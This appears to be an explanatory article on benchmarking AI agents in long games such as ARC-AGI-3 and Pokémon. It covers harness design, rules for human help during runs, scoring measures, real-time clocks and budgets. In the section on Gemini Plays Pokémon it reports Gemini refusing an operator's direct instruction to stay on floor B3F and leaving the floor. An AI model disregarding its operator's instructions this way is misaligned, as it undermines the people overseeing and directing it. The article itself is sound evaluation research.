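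Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. This suggests that much of the gain comes from better handling of the history, but that is a guess, because ARC Prize has not published scores with each feature switched on separately.

Scores from the two harnesses are easy to mix up. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes how Astra's 99.9 per cent circulated beside the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had earned its score in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Astra's score in that harness was about eight times Sol's, but the popular comparison made it look nearly thirteen times as high. TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

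### Thin or capable?

The best argument for a thin harness is that it keeps the engineer's skill out of the score. Adding a boulder solver, as happened during the first Gemini run, can raise the score without improving the model, and a company with more engineers can make more such additions. If every model has the same few aids, differences in support cannot explain the differences between scores. ARC Prize adds that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve its games under these conditions. A thin harness is also easier to inspect. Anyone can read the notes Astra kept in the Standard harness, but ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

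Supporters of capable harnesses reply that a score should measure what the model can do in use. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning through a long conversation and runs them that way in its products, so supporters argue that a harness that discards the reasoning tests a weakened agent no customer would use. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and added compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it sells access to these features and recommends benchmarks that use them. But ARC Prize found an even larger difference with Astra, so the argument does not rest on OpenAI's results alone.

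A thin harness also favors some models over others, even though they all get the same interface. A model that learned in training to rely on its earlier reasoning will lose more when the harness discards that reasoning than one that learned to write good notes. The ranking will then partly reflect how well each model works without the missing features.

In a test of long-horizon autonomy, withholding ordinary memory seems hard to justify unless the tester wants to study note-taking. Withholding knowledge of the game is much easier to justify. A reasonable rule is to allow whatever would be equally useful in a game nobody has seen, such as retained reasoning, compaction and a notepad, and to exclude anything people built from knowledge of the game being tested. Some tools will still be debatable, such as a route finder, which works on any map but needs someone to extract the map first.

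### A grid of models and harnesses

Testers can avoid choosing one side by running every model in every harness several times and putting the average scores in a grid. In this invented example, the scores are percentages of milestones reached.

| | Thin harness | Capable harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 70 | 45 |
| Model B | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Average | 35 | 75 | 55 |

A *main effect* is the average difference one factor makes. Model B averages 65 and Model A averages 45, so the main effect of the model is 20 points. The main effect of the harness is 75 − 35, or 40 points, so the harness matters twice as much as the model in this example.

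An *interaction* means that the effect of the harness depends on the model. The capable harness adds 50 points for A but only 30 for B, possibly because B can already do some of the work that the harness takes over. This shrinks the gap between the models from 30 points to 10, so someone who tested only the capable harness might think them nearly equal. Someone who compared A in the capable harness with B in the thin one would put A ahead, although B is better in both. When scores are close to 100, a strong model may gain little simply because its score has little room to rise.

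*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The models ran in their makers' coding harnesses and in three versions of VISTA, a harness designed for such visual games.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| VISTA without self-written memory | 43.3 | 21.1 |
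| VISTA with self-written memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| VISTA with self-written memory, skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Replacing the maker's harness with the plainest version of VISTA barely changed Opus's score but raised Terra's by 16.5 points. That looks like a strong interaction between model and harness, although the first row contains two different harnesses, so the models had different baselines.

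The last three rows form a proper grid. Opus gained 34.2 points and Terra 17.1 between the plainest version of VISTA and the fullest. Opus gained twice as many points, but both scores rose by about 80 per cent. Whether the model and harness interact therefore depends on the scale, and a tester should decide which scale matters before seeing the results. Points are the better choice if a customer cares how many more levels the agent will clear.

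Each VISTA version adds something to the one in the row above it, so the grid also separates the effect of self-written memory from that of skills and tools. For Terra, memory added 4.8 points, and skills and tools added 12.3. With two settings for each of five dimensions, testing every combination would mean 32 harnesses and, at five runs each, 160 runs per model. Most testers will have to vary only the one or two dimensions they have real doubts about.

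### Harnesses that the model writes itself

In the fullest VISTA version, the agent wrote its own skills and tools as it played. This seems to offer a way to settle the dispute, because the agent gets a capable harness without people designing it for the game. Continual Harness takes the idea further. The agent starts with the minimal harness, which is revised at regular intervals by a "Refiner", the same model with different instructions. The Refiner reads the recent play and looks for problems such as walking in circles or failed tool calls. It then revises the prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory in turn, and the game continues without a restart.

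Karten and colleagues compared a harness in which the model writes its own tools with the minimal and hand-built harnesses on Pokémon Red and Emerald, with at least three runs in each condition. The model-written tools closed most of the gap between the other two harnesses in button presses, but remained weaker than the hand-built harness in battles and in gyms with a lot of dialogue. On Emerald, Gemini 3.1 Pro already reached 98 per cent of the milestones in the minimal harness, so it gained mostly in cost. With its own tools it reached 100 per cent for a median of $130, down from $215. Flash-Lite fell from 20 per cent in the minimal harness to between 3 and 13 per cent, because a model that writes bad tools then has to play with them.

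Even the strong agents never used many of the skills they wrote, and they relied mainly on a small set, mostly for finding routes. It is also unclear how well a self-written harness carries over to a new run, because the paper gives conflicting results for Red. The main text reports that agents did better at every milestone when they inherited a harness and kept revising it. An appendix reports that the same condition fell below even the minimal harness after the agents replaced the inherited sub-agents with untested ones.

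A stall of about three and a half hours in the earlier Yellow Legacy run shows how a self-written tool can fail. Gemini was trying to fly to a place called the Power Plant, so it wrote a tool to operate the flight menu and noted that it must trust the tool's output. The harness ran such tools only if the agent entered the word "tool" in its list of buttons. Gemini entered "Down" instead, so the harness pressed Down without running the tool. Gemini took the result as proof that the tool worked and repeated the call 842 times during the stall. Gemini should have noticed that the Power Plant was never on the menu, but the harness's builders set the rule that made the tool fail.

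On ARC-AGI-3's public games, Karten and colleagues compared their Continual Harness with a harness based on Hermes, another agent that can save skills. Both used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Continual Harness scored 20.54 per cent for $774, and the Hermes agent scored 8.25 per cent for $5,674. Saved skills produced 62 per cent of the Continual Harness agent's actions, while the Hermes agent kept writing similar programs and discarding them. The Hermes agent completed more levels, 70 to 64, but used far more actions on them, which lowers the score. Karten and colleagues ran each agent only once per game and used different stopping rules for the two, so the difference in how the agents reused their work is probably more reliable than the exact scores.

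#### Does the harness improve, or does the agent just get more attempts?

An agent that revises its harness after each attempt also gets more attempts. Wang and colleagues tested whether the revisions added anything beyond the extra attempts. On the 89 jobs of Terminal-Bench, they compared letting the model revise a shared harness over five rounds with making five separate attempts at each job in an unchanged harness. When programs that check the answers were available, the revised harness solved 69.7 per cent of jobs on average, compared with 67.6 per cent for a single attempt in the original harness. Picking a successful answer from the five attempts in the unchanged harness solved 82.0 per cent.

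They then had the model revise the harness on 45 jobs, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested that version on 34 others. The average score was 63.2 per cent both before and after the revisions. The agent had apparently learned tricks for particular jobs rather than a better way of working.

Long games gave a different result. The 80 per cent gains in the VISTA grid came with both versions limited to 2,000 actions. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, revising the harness beat repeated attempts with a fixed one by about 11 per cent on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that games leave more room for improvement, are less familiar and provide detailed feedback. But they revised the harness separately for each game and did not test the revised versions on other games. The gains show that an agent can adapt to one game while playing it, which is valuable for a long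 run, but they do not show that the revised harness is better in general.

*Self-Harness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The model proposes small changes to its harness based on records of its own runs, and the software keeps a change only if it passes a test. Scores improved in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, without a loss on tasks held back from the model. However, the test appears to use the held-back tasks too. If so, the harness was chosen partly for its results on those tasks, and those results are weaker evidence than results on the 34 jobs that Wang and colleagues left untouched.

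#### When the work is the agent's own

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes a model that repairs its own harness from a separate model that does it from outside. A small or specialised model usually needs outside help. This distinction is a good starting point for deciding who deserves the credit, and a tester can treat the revisions as the agent's own work under four conditions:

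- **The same model makes them.** If another model does, it is part of the agent, and the report should name it. Boyd's agent was Jev and Claude Opus 5 together.
- **They come from the agent's own play.** Wang and colleagues switched off a component that searched for ready-made harnesses tuned to the benchmark, because downloading one of those would have shown only that somebody else had solved the problem.
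- **They start in the run that gets the credit.** If the agent inherits skills from an earlier run, the tester should count the cost of that run as well.
- **People leave the machinery for making them alone.** In Continual Harness, for example, nobody should change how the Refiner works once the run has started.

An agent that meets all four conditions has done its own tool-building, though its tools may still contain knowledge of the game from training.

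## Writing the rule on human help

A description of the harness covers what the agent had at the first step, but not what the operator, the person running the test, may do weeks later when the agent has been stuck for days and a short hint would free it. The operator should write a rule for this before the run starts, because almost any exception can seem reasonable once the run is under way.

### From a restart to a button press

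The table lists eight kinds of help, ordered by how much of the solution each one usually gives away.

| Help | What it can add to the score | Could a rule for autonomous runs allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting crashed software | Nothing, if the agent resumes with the same game, notes and history | Yes, after a crash that a program can detect |
| Fixing a tool | All progress beyond the point where the fault blocked the agent | Perhaps, if the tool did not do what its description promised |
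| Changing a general prompt | Fewer mistakes of one kind at every later step | Only before the next run |
| Adding a tool after a failure | A skill the agent has just shown it lacks, for the rest of the run | Only before the next run |
| Restoring a save | Another attempt, without the cost of the failed one | Only after a crash, from a save made on a schedule |
| Giving a hint | The time the agent would have spent searching, possibly the rest of the run | No |
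| Giving an instruction | The decision itself, if the agent obeys | No |
| Taking an action | Anything up to the whole task | No |

Help that reveals little about the game can still greatly raise an agent's chance of finishing. The earlier agent recovered from 90 per cent of its mistakes and finished about 3 per cent of its runs. If a new line in its general prompt raised recovery to 95 per cent, it would finish about 17 per cent, even if the line contained no facts about the game. A hint about one obstacle that stops the agent half the time can at most double its chance of finishing.

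Restoring saves can help even more. Suppose a game has ten places where failure ends the run, and the agent has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each. It finishes 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, of its runs. If the operator restores a save after the first failure at each place, the agent's chance of getting through each rises to 96 per cent, and it finishes about 66 per cent of its runs. Defeats in Pokémon rarely end the run, so restoring saves there would mostly reduce the number of steps the agent needs.

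Human speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, have rules about this too. *Emulator RTA is now allowed, with restrictions*, an old forum post on speedrun.com, sets conditions for playing on an emulator. Players may not use save states, fast-forward or slow motion, and they must submit a video of the whole run. The ban covers functions of the emulator. This distinction is also useful for agents, because it separates an agent saving through the game's own menu, which is part of playing, from an operator reloading the emulator after a defeat, which is help.

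Even a restart can help the agent if the operator is careless. An agent that has filled its context window with a mistaken theory may do better once that context is cleared, so an operator who restarts "frozen" software whenever the agent looks confused is helping it. The game, notes and history also have to be restored from the same moment. Otherwise the agent may remember winning a badge it no longer has, or know what is behind a door it has not yet opened.

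### The rules of Gemini Plays Pokémon

Joel Zhang's page *Gemini Plays Pokemon* gives different rules for his first two runs. He says that during the first run he occasionally intervened to improve the agent's general reasoning and decision-making, but gave it no walkthrough or direct instructions for particular areas. The one exception he names is the Lift Key in the hideout of Team Rocket, the game's criminal gang. Zhang told Gemini that it had to speak to a gang member twice to get the key.

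Zhang calls the need for a second conversation a bug, which the developers fixed in Pokémon Yellow. That makes the hint easier to excuse, but it was still human help. Everyone who played Blue had to discover the same thing, and an agent should be able to try a conversation again without being told to.

In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Julian Bradshaw reports that Gemini also became so confused in the same hideout that Zhang told it directly to stay on floor B3F and solve the maze there. Gemini refused and left the floor. This looks like a direct instruction for a particular area, though Zhang says he gave none.

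Zhang may not have counted an instruction that the agent disregarded, or may have thought it contained nothing Gemini didn't already know. Bradshaw is only one observer, but he was sympathetic to Zhang and praised him for being clear about what he was doing. His account is specific enough to suggest that Zhang's list of exceptions was too short. This is probably because an operator who lists only "specific hints" has to decide what counts as one. The run was on a public livestream, so there is no reason to suspect concealment.

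The maze also shows why the distinction between general improvements and specific hints is unreliable. Zhang added the pathfinder during this run, with instructions to imitate a standard search method that checks every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The direct instruction had achieved nothing, but according to a notice on the stream, this general improvement enabled Gemini to solve the B3F maze.

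"General" can also cover very different kinds of advice. Bradshaw quotes Zhang as saying that he edited the prompt to discourage Gemini from planning routes between floors, because the model had begun to imagine things. That warning might help in many games. Followers of the stream recall a prompt telling Gemini to use Surf, a move for crossing water, when a long route has water in the middle. That advice applies across much of Pokémon Blue but is useless in a game without Surf.

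The harness kept changing during the first run, so no single version was used from beginning to end. A late change might have broken something the agent needed in an early cave, and the finished run would not have revealed it.

The rule for the second run dealt with this problem. Zhang wiped the agent's memory and promised not to intervene unless Gemini was "hard-stuck due to a system limitation". He said he might wait weeks before deciding that it was, and would then make the necessary improvements and start the game again.

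The required restart is the best part of this rule. An operator who must throw away 300 hours of play to make a repair has a strong reason to leave the agent alone, and any run that finishes will have used one harness throughout. The weak part is the term "system limitation", which Zhang doesn't define. If Gemini cannot push a boulder onto a switch, the cause could be the model's reasoning or the way the harness describes the room, and the person who has to decide which also wants the run to succeed.

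A frozen harness also needs a more exact description. Zhang writes on his page that the run he restarted on 22 May had "minor harness improvements" over the one he abandoned, and a paragraph later that prompts and tools had not changed. He also writes that the number of actions between summaries could change during the experiment. These are probably small matters, but that number affects what the agent remembers. A version number for the complete harness, including its settings, would have removed the doubt about what changed.

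### Jev and its 474 changes

Andrew Boyd's run of Pokémon Red with Jev had far more help than either of these Gemini runs. Boyd announced the project on 17 September 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Pokémon Rosso completato da un’IA con l’aiuto di Claude Opus 5*, and Jev became champion on 23 September. Tom's Hardware reports that most of the 474 entries in the list of harness changes describe a failure from the game log and the change made in response. If all the entries date from those six days, the harness changed about once every 18 minutes.

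Many of the failures were simple loops. Jev walked into one closed entrance 53 times, and used the same ladder 124 times in ten minutes. When Jev was caught in a loop, the harness began prompting it for a decision every six seconds instead of about once a second. Claude Opus 5 also cut the text sent to Jev by about two thirds and replaced numbers with words, using notes from the company that makes Jev. Those two changes suit the model and would probably help it in other games. Viewers' tips, by contrast, came from people watching Jev get stuck in this game.

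For a model that can only choose from a list, changing the list is more powerful than changing a prompt. If a cave has four exits and someone removes the three wrong ones from the list, Jev will leave by the right one. This edit to the harness has the same effect as pressing the button for Jev. Rewording an option can also act as a hint.

Under the rule for the second Gemini run, Jev would have had to start over after any one of these mid-run changes. Boyd disclosed the changes publicly. His run is good evidence that Jev, Opus 5, Boyd and his viewers could together finish Pokémon Red in under a week, but very weak evidence of how far Jev would get with any single version of the harness.

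### When another model helps

Advice from a second model is not in itself human help, so whether Opus 5 gave Jev human help depends on how far people steered Opus 5. The critic in Zhang's harness commented on a fixed schedule, and in the second run nobody chose the timing or subject of its comments. It was part of the agent, like the pathfinder. A stronger model from another company would also be part of the agent, as long as the operator set it up in advance. Both models would get credit for the result, but the run could still be autonomous.

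The situation changes if the operator decides when to call the helper, what to ask it, or which of its answers to pass on. A question such as "Could the guard have more to say?" already contains the hint. One test is whether the helper would have done the same if everyone involved had been asleep. Zhang's critic passes this test in the second run, but Boyd's arrangement fails it because some improvements began with a tip from a viewer.

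A harness with fixed code can still give the agent new human advice during a run. In their comparison of Pokémon systems, Karten and colleagues list Twitch chat, the live comments from a stream's viewers, as part of the feedback that the Nunu AI agent received. Zhang let viewers interact with Gemini only after it had finished its first game, and he removed the feature for the second run. He hoped to restore it later in a form that kept hints out. Web search can also bring in advice if the agent can find a forum where viewers are discussing its latest mistake.

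Help can also come from a document. In *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Mathiesen includes an advertisement for his company's software guide in which one of the game's characters explains that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". A guide fixed before the run starts does not make the run less autonomous, but whoever wrote it has already done much of the planning.

### Help between runs

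Operators also learn from watching agents fail, and a frozen harness can contain what they learned. David Hershey told Engadget that he spent an "ungodly number of hours" tinkering to get early versions of Claude as far as Professor Oak, who gives the player a first Pokémon. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* confirms that his harness kept changing fairly often between runs. The many prompt changes described in *Research Notes* also came from watching Claude 3.7 play. Zhang reasonably objected that Claude's harness had been through the same kind of refinement as Gemini's, but before the stream began.

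These changes don't count as interventions if the operator makes them before a run starts. But if the next run uses the same game, the harness contains knowledge of the test, much as a contaminated model does. Suppose a game has six places where an agent gets stuck, and the operator fixes one after each run and restarts. The seventh run may then reach the end without intervention. That run follows the rule and shows that the harness now covers those six places, but it doesn't show what the agent would do at a seventh.

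All engineering learns from failure. Developers who build agents for customers notice where the model goes wrong and add special handling, so an agent without any such work would be unrealistic. This is a good argument for allowing the work if the claim is about the game the developers worked on. Similarly, a business that wants an agent to process the same invoices every day should welcome a harness that developers have already fixed after it failed on those invoices.

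The reply is much weaker when somebody uses the result to predict performance on a new task. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had crafted by hand. It scored 97.1 per cent in an environment they knew and 0 per cent in an unfamiliar one. This is only one pair of environments, and the score might have dropped less with a less specialised harness, but the first score could not have predicted the second.

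The remedy is to test the frozen harness on a game or level that its builders have not seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) does this with its puzzle games, which also avoid language and outside knowledge.

Building an unseen game as long as Pokémon would be expensive, and the game would stop being unseen after the first public run. A cheaper option is to develop the harness on the first half of an obscure game, freeze it, and score only the second half. The operator must avoid reading about the second half. The agent still benefits from lessons from the first half about the game's menus and graphics, but the harness can't contain fixes for each place where an earlier agent got stuck in the second half.

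### What existing competitions allow

Three tests deal with human help in quite different ways. The first is the PokéAgent Challenge, which had a speedrunning track on Pokémon Emerald. The second is ARC Prize, which has a policy for the scores it verifies. The third is a game-agent competition on AIcrowd, based on a set of games called Orak. The competition's organisers clarified their rules in AIcrowd's *Announcement*.

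| Question | PokéAgent speedrunning | ARC Prize verified scores | Orak on AIcrowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people help during a run? | The rules call the runs "autonomous", but teams have to document any human feedback | ARC Prize runs the tests itself | The announcement has no clause on this |
| Can prompts contain knowledge of the test? | Yes in practice, though the organisers forbid "heavy heuristics" | The policy aims to give nobody extra information or strategy | Yes, without limit |
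| Which tools can the agent use? | Most, if a neural network produces the final action | By default, only the actions built into the game | A calculator |
| Is the test unseen? | No | Yes | Partly, because maps and names can change |

The PokéAgent Challenge's *Official Competition Rules* use the word "autonomous" without defining it. Appendix A of the later paper by Karten and colleagues adds no rule about human input. The track's web page requires a neural network to produce the final action. This stops a person from pressing the buttons but not from typing a hint into the model's prompt.

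On that page, the organisers also ask teams to describe any "human-in-the-loop" feedback, and state that such details don't affect the main ranking. A team could read this as permission to help its agent as long as it discloses the help, but the organisers could then disqualify the run as not autonomous. The PokéAgent Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* are similarly unclear because they forbid "heavy heuristics", meaning too many hand-written rules, without giving a limit.

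The competition protected against human help better indirectly, by requiring prize winners to deliver, within 14 days, code from which the organisers could reproduce the winning run. A run that relied on advice given during play would be hard to reproduce. Teams also had to play through the official emulator interface and submit logs and a video. But the rules did not limit learning between runs, and teams could submit up to five times a day for months, always on the same route to the first badge.

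ARC Prize relies on controlling how the test is run. It wants every test-taker, human or machine, to face the same procedure. It keeps the scored tasks hidden and leaves tools such as code execution off unless the published configuration lists them. It also limits help between runs by telling AI companies not to expect repeated rounds of feedback to improve their models.

Outside developers who want ARC Prize to verify a score must supply a notebook that starts with one click and finishes within 12 hours. ARC Prize may reject the notebook if it needs manual intervention or troubleshooting. This rule is about getting the software to run, but it also keeps anyone from steering the agent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* is less protected against human help because developers report most of the scores themselves, though submissions must be general-purpose and reproducible.

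The Orak organisers discussed a ban on walkthroughs at a public meeting. A participant described training an agent on the competition's games, recording its play and condensing the lessons into a prompt, which raised the question of whether such a prompt was a walkthrough. The participant also pointed out that language models have already read plenty of Pokémon walkthroughs in training. The organisers agreed that the ban was ambiguous and dropped it. They rely instead on hidden tests in which a Mario level may have a new layout, or the Pokémon, characters and moves may have new names.

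A rule that requires an unseen test is easier to enforce than a ban on walkthroughs, since nobody has to decide whether a prompt is a walkthrough. The Pokémon test is only partly unseen, however, because its seven milestones stay the same. A prompt that lists them in order remains useful even if every name in the game changes.

These methods work for tests that last hours and end on the organisers' computers, or that the organisers can repeat. A livestream that runs for weeks on the operator's own computer meets neither condition, so its rule has to define human help directly.

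### A model rule

An operator could adapt the following text for a long game.

1. Before the first step, the operator publishes this rule, the goal and a version number for the complete harness.
2. The agent starts a new game with empty notes.
3. After the first step, nobody changes the model version, prompts, tools, code or settings. The agent can write notes and, if the published harness provides for it, its own tools.
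4. Nobody gives the agent facts, advice or instructions by any route, including chat, a helper model, or a web page written after the start.
5. Nobody presses a button, writes to the game's memory or edits the agent's notes.
6. Helper models are part of the agent. Their instructions, and the conditions under which the harness calls them, stay fixed.
7. After a crash, the operator restarts the software from the latest scheduled save, with notes and history from the same moment. An agent that is stuck has not crashed.
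8. The operator can repair a broken connection to the model or the emulator, provided that what the agent sees and can do stays identical.
9. Any other change or help makes all later progress "assisted", whether or not it worked. For an autonomous result, the operator must start again.
10. The operator numbers every attempt and lists earlier runs of the same game that influenced the harness. A claim about unfamiliar games needs a run on one.

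Line 8 is stricter than Zhang's rule because it replaces "system limitation" with something an outsider can check. Line 9 is more lenient in one respect. If an operator gives a hint after six badges, those six still count as an autonomous result.

### Five borderline cases

Under line 9, everything after the instruction to stay on floor B3F would be assisted, even though Gemini disregarded it. To excuse help that failed, the operator would have to know what the agent would have done without it. The instruction also stays in the agent's history until the next compaction, and the agent could return to it later.

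The second case is the stall in the Yellow Legacy run, when Gemini kept entering "Down" where the harness expected the word "tool". Under the model rule, the operator could not make the harness accept both words, even if they saw the problem as a limitation of the system, because no connection had broken. A drawback is that the rule would also forbid help if the instructions for the tool had been wrong, so the agent would suffer for a mistake by the people who built its harness. Operators can reduce this risk by testing every tool in a short trial before the run starts.

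Suppose the agent loses to the champion and the emulator crashes ten minutes later. The latest scheduled save is from just before the battle, so a restart gives the agent another chance to win it. Line 7 allows this because the schedule, not a person, determined which save was used. If the operator had looked through several saves and picked that one, the later progress would count as assisted. The restart must also return the agent's notes to their state at the time of the save, or the agent will begin the battle knowing the champion's team.

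A provider may also withdraw a model during a run of several weeks, and the operator may want to continue with the newer version. Line 8 does not cover this change, since the new model may understand the same screen differently. The autonomous run ends when the old model is withdrawn, and its result is the milestones reached by then. A result for the new model requires a fresh start, such as the one Hershey gave Claude Opus 4.6.

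The last case is the Deepest team's Guidebook from the PokéAgent competition. Under the model rule, the team can call its agent autonomous if the team finished the Guidebook before the run started and nobody helped afterwards. But the Guidebook's advice about Emerald would be no use in an unfamiliar game. The team could claim that its agent reached the first badge without human help during the run, but not that the agent worked out the route itself.

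## Scoring, budgets and repeated runs

After setting the rule on human help, the tester must decide how to score a run, when to end it and how many times to repeat it. Each decision can change which agent looks better, so the tester should make them all before seeing any results.

### What each score rewards

| Score | What it rewards | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones reached | Partial progress, even in a run that never finishes | How much harder some milestones are than others |
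| Completion | Getting past every obstacle | Any difference between agents that all finish or all fail |
| Wall-clock time | Quick thinking and fast servers | Wasted moves, if the agent makes them quickly |
| Steps | Getting a lot done with each decision | How long the model thinks and how many buttons it presses per step |
| Button presses | Short routes | How many decisions the agent needed, and what they cost |
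| Tokens | Brief reasoning and a compact history | Differences in price between models |
| Money | Cheap models, and sparing use of expensive ones | Whether a low cost reflects good play or just a low price |

Scoring by milestones suits agents that rarely finish, but milestones are seldom equally hard. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed nearly all the milestones in Pokémon Red when it reached Victory Road, and it then stayed there for months. Counting button presses avoids the problem that longer button sequences caused for Opus 4.7's step count, but it gives a press that closes a line of dialogue the same weight as one that chooses a move in battle.

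Ranking models by the tokens they use can give a quite different order from ranking them by cost. In the PokéAgent Challenge's battling track, where agents fight each other, Karten and colleagues recorded about 6,200 output tokens per turn for MiniMax M2.5 and 4,300 for GPT-5.2, but a game cost $0.12 with MiniMax and $1.25 with GPT-5.2.

Some tests combine two measures in one score, as ARC-AGI-3 does with levels and actions. If a typical first-time player completes a level in *h* actions and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is:

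score = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

The ratio of the person's actions to the agent's is squared, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3*, an agent that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1 per cent. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. *VISTA* gives level 5 five times the weight of level 1, so an agent that completes only the first three levels of a five-level game can score at most 6/15, or 40 per cent. Squaring the ratio heavily penalises trial and error, but the agent can think for as long as it likes between actions without losing points.

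### How the score changed the PokéAgent ranking

The PokéAgent speedrunning track ranked agents first by the share of 15 milestones they reached on the way to Pokémon Emerald's first badge. Agents that reached all 15 were ranked by time, with the number of steps used only to break ties. Two runs rarely take the same time to the second, so the number of steps had almost no effect on the ranking.

Six of the 22 teams with valid submissions reached the badge. The table lists four of them alongside the baselines that Karten and colleagues measured. A dash marks a missing figure.

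| Player or agent | Time (h:min:s) | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | About 0:18:00 | – |
| Heatz (1st) | 0:40:13 | 1,608 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (2nd) | 1:14:43 | – |
| Average human players | 1:22:05 | – |
| Anthonys (3rd) | 1:29:17 | – |
| Deepest (5th) | 2:04:29 | 649 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, organisers' harness | About 2:24:00 on average | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, organisers' harness | From 6:25:00 to 20:45:00 | – |

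Heatz had the fastest time of the six, but Deepest took the fewest steps. Heatz needed about 1.5 seconds per step and Deepest about 11.5, because Heatz played with a small neural network trained for the route, while Deepest had to wait for Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason.

The low step count doesn't prove that Deepest planned better, because its Guidebook specified where the agent should go and its route finder could probably cover a long walk in one step. Deepest's result would still be more attractive for tasks in which every action is expensive, such as placing orders with a supplier.

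The baseline scores conflict in the same way. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest of the five models in the organisers' harness, but it used more actions than Gemini 3 Pro.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached every milestone, but its slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest. A tester who saw only one of these two runs would conclude that Sonnet took either less than three times or more than eight times as long as Gemini 3 Flash's average, depending on the run.

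### Should the game wait for the model?

In the speedrunning track, the game keeps running while the model thinks. The Claude, Gemini and GPT streams freeze the emulator between steps, so a slow model takes more hours but misses nothing. Even when the game keeps running, delays do fairly little harm in Pokémon because battles wait for the player to choose a move, whereas in an action game the character can die before a slow model answers.

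In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's response time affects its play in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, all described to the model in text. They ran the same tasks with and without pausing the game while the model decided. Without pauses, the harness kept applying the model's previous action until it answered. In one Snake game, turning left was safe when the model received the board. The model took 824 milliseconds to answer, but the snake moved every 667, so it went down a square before turning, and the late turn led to its death.

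With pauses, GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev, the model that only picks from a list of options, in five of the six types of game. Without pauses, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100, while Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to respond and Jev took about half a second. Speed alone was not enough for a high score, since another model that responded slightly faster than Jev averaged only 1.65.

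A response can be slow because the model writes a lot before acting or because the server is slow. To separate these causes, *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 web and game tasks with three clocks. The first follows real time, and the second stops while the model thinks. The third, a "token clock", moves the task forward by one simulated second for every 64 tokens the model generates. A model that writes 640 tokens before acting acts ten seconds late, however fast its server is.

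Claude Opus 5 completed 70 per cent of the tasks with pauses, 30 per cent with the token clock and 14 per cent in real time. The token clock accounts for 40 of the 56 points lost between pauses and real time, so the length of the model's reasoning probably mattered more than the speed of its server. The clock's rate of 64 tokens per second is close to the speed of many real systems, but a different rate would change that split.

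The clock can also change which settings work best. More reasoning effort helped all six models that Tang and colleagues tested with pauses, but had mixed effects when time was passing. A tester who chooses the effort level in a paused game may therefore pick the wrong one for a live game.

#### When pausing is fairer

Pausing is fairer when the tester wants to measure planning and memory. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of 34 browser games, pauses its games by default while the model responds, because a slower model would otherwise face a harder situation each time it acted. An agent could also do worse in real time because many other customers were using the same model and slowing the provider's servers.

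The PokéAgent organisers ran into this problem in their battling track. The usual limit of 60 to 90 seconds per turn was too short for many language models, and agents that ran low on time either switched to simpler methods or ran out and lost. The organisers later added a separate leaderboard with almost unlimited thinking time.

Some games become nearly useless as tests of reasoning when they run live, because several different agents can all score zero. *Orak* (2025), which tested models that are now old, reports that every model in its StarCraft test scored zero at the hard level when the game ran without pauses. At the easy level, all three models had perfect scores with pauses, but only GPT-4o kept its score in real time, even though it took 27 seconds per step and GPT-4o mini took 20.

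In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), GPT-6 Luna solved only 29.8 per cent of real-time tasks even when the environment paused to wait for it, so slow responses cannot be the only cause of its failures. Pausing also helped it with tasks that required reasoning about a changing scene but no quick action.

A live clock is the right choice when the real job is time-sensitive, such as bidding in an auction. For a long Pokémon run, pausing the clock makes more sense, with the total hours reported beside the main score because they still matter to anyone paying for the run or waiting for its result.

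### Budgets and stopping rules

An agent that is stuck in a long game can go on playing indefinitely, so somebody has to decide when the run ends. If the operator decides during the run, an agent that the operator believes in may get an extra week while another is cut short. A rule published in advance avoids this. For example:

The run ends when the agent reaches the final milestone, goes 30,000 steps without a new milestone, or hits a limit of 100,000 steps, 30 days or $2,000 in model fees at the prices on the starting date. Whichever happens first decides the result.

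Step, money and time limits favour different agents. A step limit gives every agent the same number of decisions, however much computation it uses for each one. A money limit lets a cheap model make more decisions than an expensive one, which is useful to a customer but makes the models' abilities harder to compare. A time limit penalises slow models even if the game pauses. The tester should therefore report which limit ended each run.

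"Stuck" is the hardest condition to define. A rule that ended a run after 50,000 steps in one building would have stopped Claude Opus 4.5 in Silph Co., although the model eventually got through. A shorter limit saves money but ends more runs that would have recovered. A run that reaches the limit counts as a failure to finish under that rule, but this does not show that the agent would never have finished.

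Testers should also tell the agent its budget if they expect it to use that budget sensibly. An agent with $5 left may do better to try a promising plan than to keep exploring.

### What a fixed budget does to a score

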